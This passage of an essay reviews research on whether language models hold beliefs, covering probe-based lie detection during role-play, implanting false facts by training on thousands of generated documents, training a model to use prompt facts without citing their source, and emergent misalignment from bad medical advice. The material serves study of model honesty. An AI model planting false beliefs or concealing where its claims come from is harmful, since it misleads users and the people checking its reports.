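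*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a simulator from its characters. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions", but a character can appear to have them if the model plays it convincingly. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) goes further and credits characters with mental states because this makes conversations easier to predict and explain, which fits the second account of belief. It describes characters as arising within a conversation, where a user and one or more models sustain them. Since services such as ChatGPT typically use several models for one character, the paper holds that the character isn't part of any single model.

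Some beliefs would belong most naturally to a single conversation. If a user mentions that her sister has moved to Lisbon, the model can use this for the rest of the conversation, but not in a new one unless the developer has added some form of memory. Smolin and Wilder also found that models' inferred beliefs changed as the models reasoned, so what one instance believes may differ from what the underlying model believes.

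The two accounts of belief tend to attribute beliefs to different things. Under interpretationism, the pamphlet's author is a good candidate, because we can predict page after page from one set of beliefs. GPT-2 is a poor candidate, because no single opinion about the shape of the earth predicts both the pamphlet and the textbook. On the first account, GPT-2 could believe the earth is round if some internal state represented the earth as round whoever was writing, and if the network used that state to make its predictions. Probes recovered correct answers while a model wrote as the mistaken Bob, which is evidence of such a state, but not that the model used it to make predictions.

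Researchers who study lying in AI assistants have a practical reason to specify whose beliefs they mean. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) choose those of the default assistant. They define a default belief as an answer the assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they count any contradiction of it as a lie, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. They chose this definition for safety, because a false answer can mislead users regardless of why the model gave it.

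They then had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer. In the hardest test, they placed the assistant's true answers and the character's false ones after the same instructions to play the character. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. With Llama 3.3 70B, earlier probes scored between 0.33 and 0.90. Many seemed to respond to something other than truth, such as whether an answer followed its instructions. A new probe, whose training included prompts demanding false answers, scored 0.98. So a probe can often read the assistant's view while the model is playing someone who disagrees. But von Klinski and colleagues settled by definition whose belief to look for, and they did not test whether the model uses that belief.

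Their definition works because post-training makes one speaker the default. GPT-2 has no default speaker, so "The earth is flat" in the pamphlet is as much GPT-2's own sentence as "The earth is round" in the textbook. If either sentence expresses a belief, the belief must belong either to the author GPT-2 is portraying or to something in the network that stays the same in both texts.

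## Tests of whether language models have beliefs

An assistant model is easier to test for beliefs than GPT-2 because it speaks as one character by default. The main experiments so far have all used models with post-training, so they can show whether something in such a model works like a belief, but not whether training on text prediction alone would have produced it.

### One number behind sixteen answers

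A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease will state a high probability, recommend a test and accept a bet on the result. Smolin and Wilder checked whether models' answers were consistent in this way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In medicine, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the game Werewolf, where players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, it read part of a game and judged one player. In social science, it read about a survey experiment and judged which of two conditions would have the higher average result.

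For each case, the models answered 16 questions. Three asked for a probability, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to test the patient. The other 12 set four standards for saying yes, each in three ways:

| Test the patient if the probability of disease is at least | Cost of missing a case, compared with an unnecessary test | Points won on a bet if the patient has the disease (1 lost if not) |
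|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 times | 2 |
| 20% | 4 times | 4 |
| 10% | 9 times | 9 |
| 5% | 19 times | 19 |

The entries in each row are equivalent for someone who wants the best average result. At a probability of 20%, for example, a bet that wins four points or loses one breaks even, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no question, the formula is

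logit P(yes) = a + b × logit(z)

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Each question has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. If a is 2.77 and b is 2, the model says yes 16% of the time when z is 10%, 50% of the time when z is 20%, and 75% of the time when z is 30%. The probability that the model states as a number sets the scale, because the method treats z as the average of such statements.

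The researchers estimated a and b from some of the cases, then tested the formula on new ones. They inferred z from a model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For the most capable models, concordance (how often the predictions put two cases in the right order) was roughly 0.8 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing. R² was between 60% and 90%. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The predictions also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the areas and applied it to the third.

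Weaker models were much less predictable. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to recommend the equivalent test, an inconsistency that mostly disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder think even weaker models have degrees of belief but don't reliably turn them into decisions.

They also had two models reason about a case five times and, after each one, state a probability five times. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which reasoning the model had just written.

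The results support attributing beliefs to capable models on the interpretationist account, which looks only at behaviour. Smolin and Wilder don't claim more than that, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. For example, a medical risk calculator that computed a probability from the patient's age and compared it with the required standard would pass the kidney test almost perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator works only for kidneys, while the same models also handled Werewolf and survey experiments.

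The prompts also told the models to reason before answering. A model could therefore have written out a probability each time and applied the standard to it, without any lasting internal state. And the method measures consistency, so a model that consistently overestimated the risk of disease could do just as well.

### Cakes baked at 450 degrees

The patients and games were new to the models, so these answers reveal little about the facts stored in the models' parameters. One problem with probing for stored beliefs is that statements researchers know to be true are usually also widely believed. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inventing false facts and training a model to believe them.

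The researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that took it for granted, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama to predict these documents, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Some of the facts were plausible, such as an invented event in a golfer's career, and others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

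One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the trained model would use this fact in related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Across the 24 facts, the trained models mostly gave answers that fitted the false claims, though less reliably for the absurd ones. A model that was only given a persuasive prompt asserting the fact also did well. Editing the parameters directly, without any documents, worked poorly.

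The trained models kept most of their false claims when challenged, while the prompted ones often gave them up. In one test, the researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Having a trained reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. A model told to pretend that a fact was true did well on direct questions but failed when told to examine its own reasoning, so the trained models were probably not just pretending.

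The absurd facts held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, the model correctly called it false, so no single belief about gravity predicts both responses.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models, using truth probes trained on ordinary facts. The probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the probes gave the same result for prompted models, which abandoned the claims under pressure, so a probe's result is weak evidence by itself. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. The detected falsehoods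 may still have functioned as beliefs, because the probes may have picked up on the wording of the invented documents, which expressed surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

The variety of the documents mattered most for whether the model used a fact beyond direct questions. When all 40,000 documents paraphrased one description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact much less in indirect ones, which fits the earlier experiments with biographies. Attributing the claims to well-known institutions instead of fictional ones made no difference. This is consistent with the finding by Krasheninnikov and colleagues that models learn less from unreliable sources, because here the model had no record of which sources had been right before.

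In this experiment, predicting documents about cakes changed how Llama wrote code and estimated budgets, so it learned more than which words go together. The claims it learned were false, but that did little to stop it from using them in other tasks, as long as they didn't conflict too badly with its other knowledge. However, Llama had already been through pretraining and post-training, which may have taught it how to use new facts.

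The tests cover both behaviour and activations, so they bear on both accounts of belief. They show that an implanted claim can work much like a fact the model learned in the usual way. Someone who denies that the model believes such facts can therefore also deny that it believes implanted claims.

Training a model to do well on such tests creates another problem. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They counted an answer as a success if it relied on the fact without mentioning its source. On simple questions about facts that weren't in its training, the success rate rose from 9% to 65% after training on 100 facts, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The model was easier to talk out of these facts than a model trained on documents about each fact.

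Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source, and the success rate rose further. But they warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy, because a model can learn to hide the source without believing the fact any more firmly. As a check, they translated activations in the middle layers into words. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained a true one, but in the trained models they came up no more often. This is evidence against hidden disbelief, but the trained models might represent disbelief in a way that this method misses.

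### Darwin and the aether

A model can also state falsehoods because it is playing someone who believes them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests whether playing a character changes what the model internally treats as true. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and a smaller assistant play 15 characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they collected false claims the character would have accepted, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether, and false claims the character would have rejected.

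When a prompt gave the model a role, it answered every question about its identity in character. But the role hardly changed how truth probes scored the character's false beliefs. False claims lost slightly less of their score if the character would have accepted them.

The researchers then compared three kinds of further training. The first used 300 questions with answers in character. The second, called Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a description of the character's outlook over its usual ones, and then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. The third used no historical character. It trained the model on bad medical advice, which can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the table, a shift of 1 would move a claim from the probe's average score for false statements to its average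 for true ones:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in probe score | Defended the false claim when challenged | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable because it covers different claims, and its probe score is for statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities.

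To challenge a claim, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After training on answers in character, the model defended claims that the character accepted 65% of the time when they were true and 14% of the time when they were false. Assistants tend to give way when challenged, but that alone would not explain the difference. The model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. If we credited a model speaking as Darwin with Darwin's beliefs, we would predict its first answer well but its response to a challenge badly.

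On both accounts, light role-play seems to leave the assistant's beliefs mostly unchanged, as we would expect if the model only simulates the character. Deeper training changes them more. After Open Character Training, Llama also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Slocum and colleagues used prompts meant to convince the model that a claim was true, and these changed what truth probes detected. The study's prompt about Darwin instead describes a person who believed a claim. The network may process the two kinds of prompt differently, as a reader would, which could explain why the results seem to conflict.

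Another limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the probes might detect how plausible or familiar a claim sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. When challenged, the model was more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. It defended about 27% of claims with scores one standard deviation above the mean, compared with 7% of those one standard deviation below. Herrmann and Levinstein count something as a belief only if the network uses it, and this correlation doesn't show that the network used what the probes detected.

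### Reactions to a late bus

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on first-person text that hardly ever stated the belief behind it. They used a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that a person's belief about themselves affects how they react, what they remember, how they explain events and whether they try. For example, someone who thinks they are incapable may blame themselves for a late bus.

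The researchers took ten instruction-tuned models and trained a separate version of each on one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. The training text for each belief was about 340 brief reactions to everyday events. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question had six replies, one for each belief, so a model choosing at random would pick the trained belief about 17% of the time. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, such as how to explain an event or what one remembers, the models chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training.

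A generally gloomy or cheerful tone doesn't fully explain this. When a model trained on a negative belief chose one of the three negative replies, it chose the one expressing that belief about half the time. The same was true of positive beliefs. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce the pattern.

The training also changed the models' answers to factual questions. When "I don't know" was an option, models trained on being incapable chose it about three to six times as often as models trained on being capable, even on questions that both could answer. Without that option, the two groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. The training therefore changed how often the models answered questions they could get right.

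Wu and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, to mean a pattern of responses like the one the theory predicts in people. The evidence fits interpretationism best, but one of their experiments also bears on the other account. They calculated how training had changed the activations on one kind of question, then added that change to the activations of a model without that training. This also shifted the model's choices on the other kinds of question, and the largest shifts were 30% to 60% of the effect of training. The experiment shows that the change in activations can affect what the model chooses, which a probe can't show.

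It is less clear that the change is a belief about the model itself. Judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in the training text, changed about as much as judgements about the self. For one model, the researchers also subtracted the score each reply got after a neutral opening. This reduced the shift from more than 20 points to about 6, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. The model may have become more likely to choose certain replies whatever the situation.

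Prompts that described the belief also reproduced most of the effects on behaviour. Someone who thinks models only play roles could therefore say that the training gave the model a new default character, an insecure person who often says "I don't know". The researchers didn't test whether the models would change their answers when given contrary evidence, as we would expect someone who held the belief to do.

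### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

People usually present themselves as believing what they assert. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could well be true, yet would be absurd to assert. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models recognise this and why. The models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open ones, answered questions as assistants.

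Most of the models judged such sentences as people do, as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. Their judgments also depended on what the speaker was doing. In one story, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and comment on it. She reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to it, and the models accepted her words much more often than when she asserted them. The increase was 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

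A model could do this by working out what Robin must believe, or by applying a rule it had read. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations to the models and asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences. Separately, they gave them each sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. A model that reasons about speakers should answer the two questions consistently.

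The models' answers often didn't match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say the walkway was not safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that." But when told that she had said that sentence, they considered the same situation possible. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore in most of their written reasoning.

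Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, without deriving it from what an assertion requires of a speaker. This conclusion may be too strong, because they compared the models with a theory of how people communicate, and people might also answer the two kinds of question inconsistently. They also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached its answer.

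The test isn't direct evidence for or against either account of belief, because it measures what the models infer from Robin's assertions, not what the models' own assertions express. A model can correctly answer that Robin shouldn't assert what she doesn't believe and still write "The earth is flat" when prompted to play a flat-earther.
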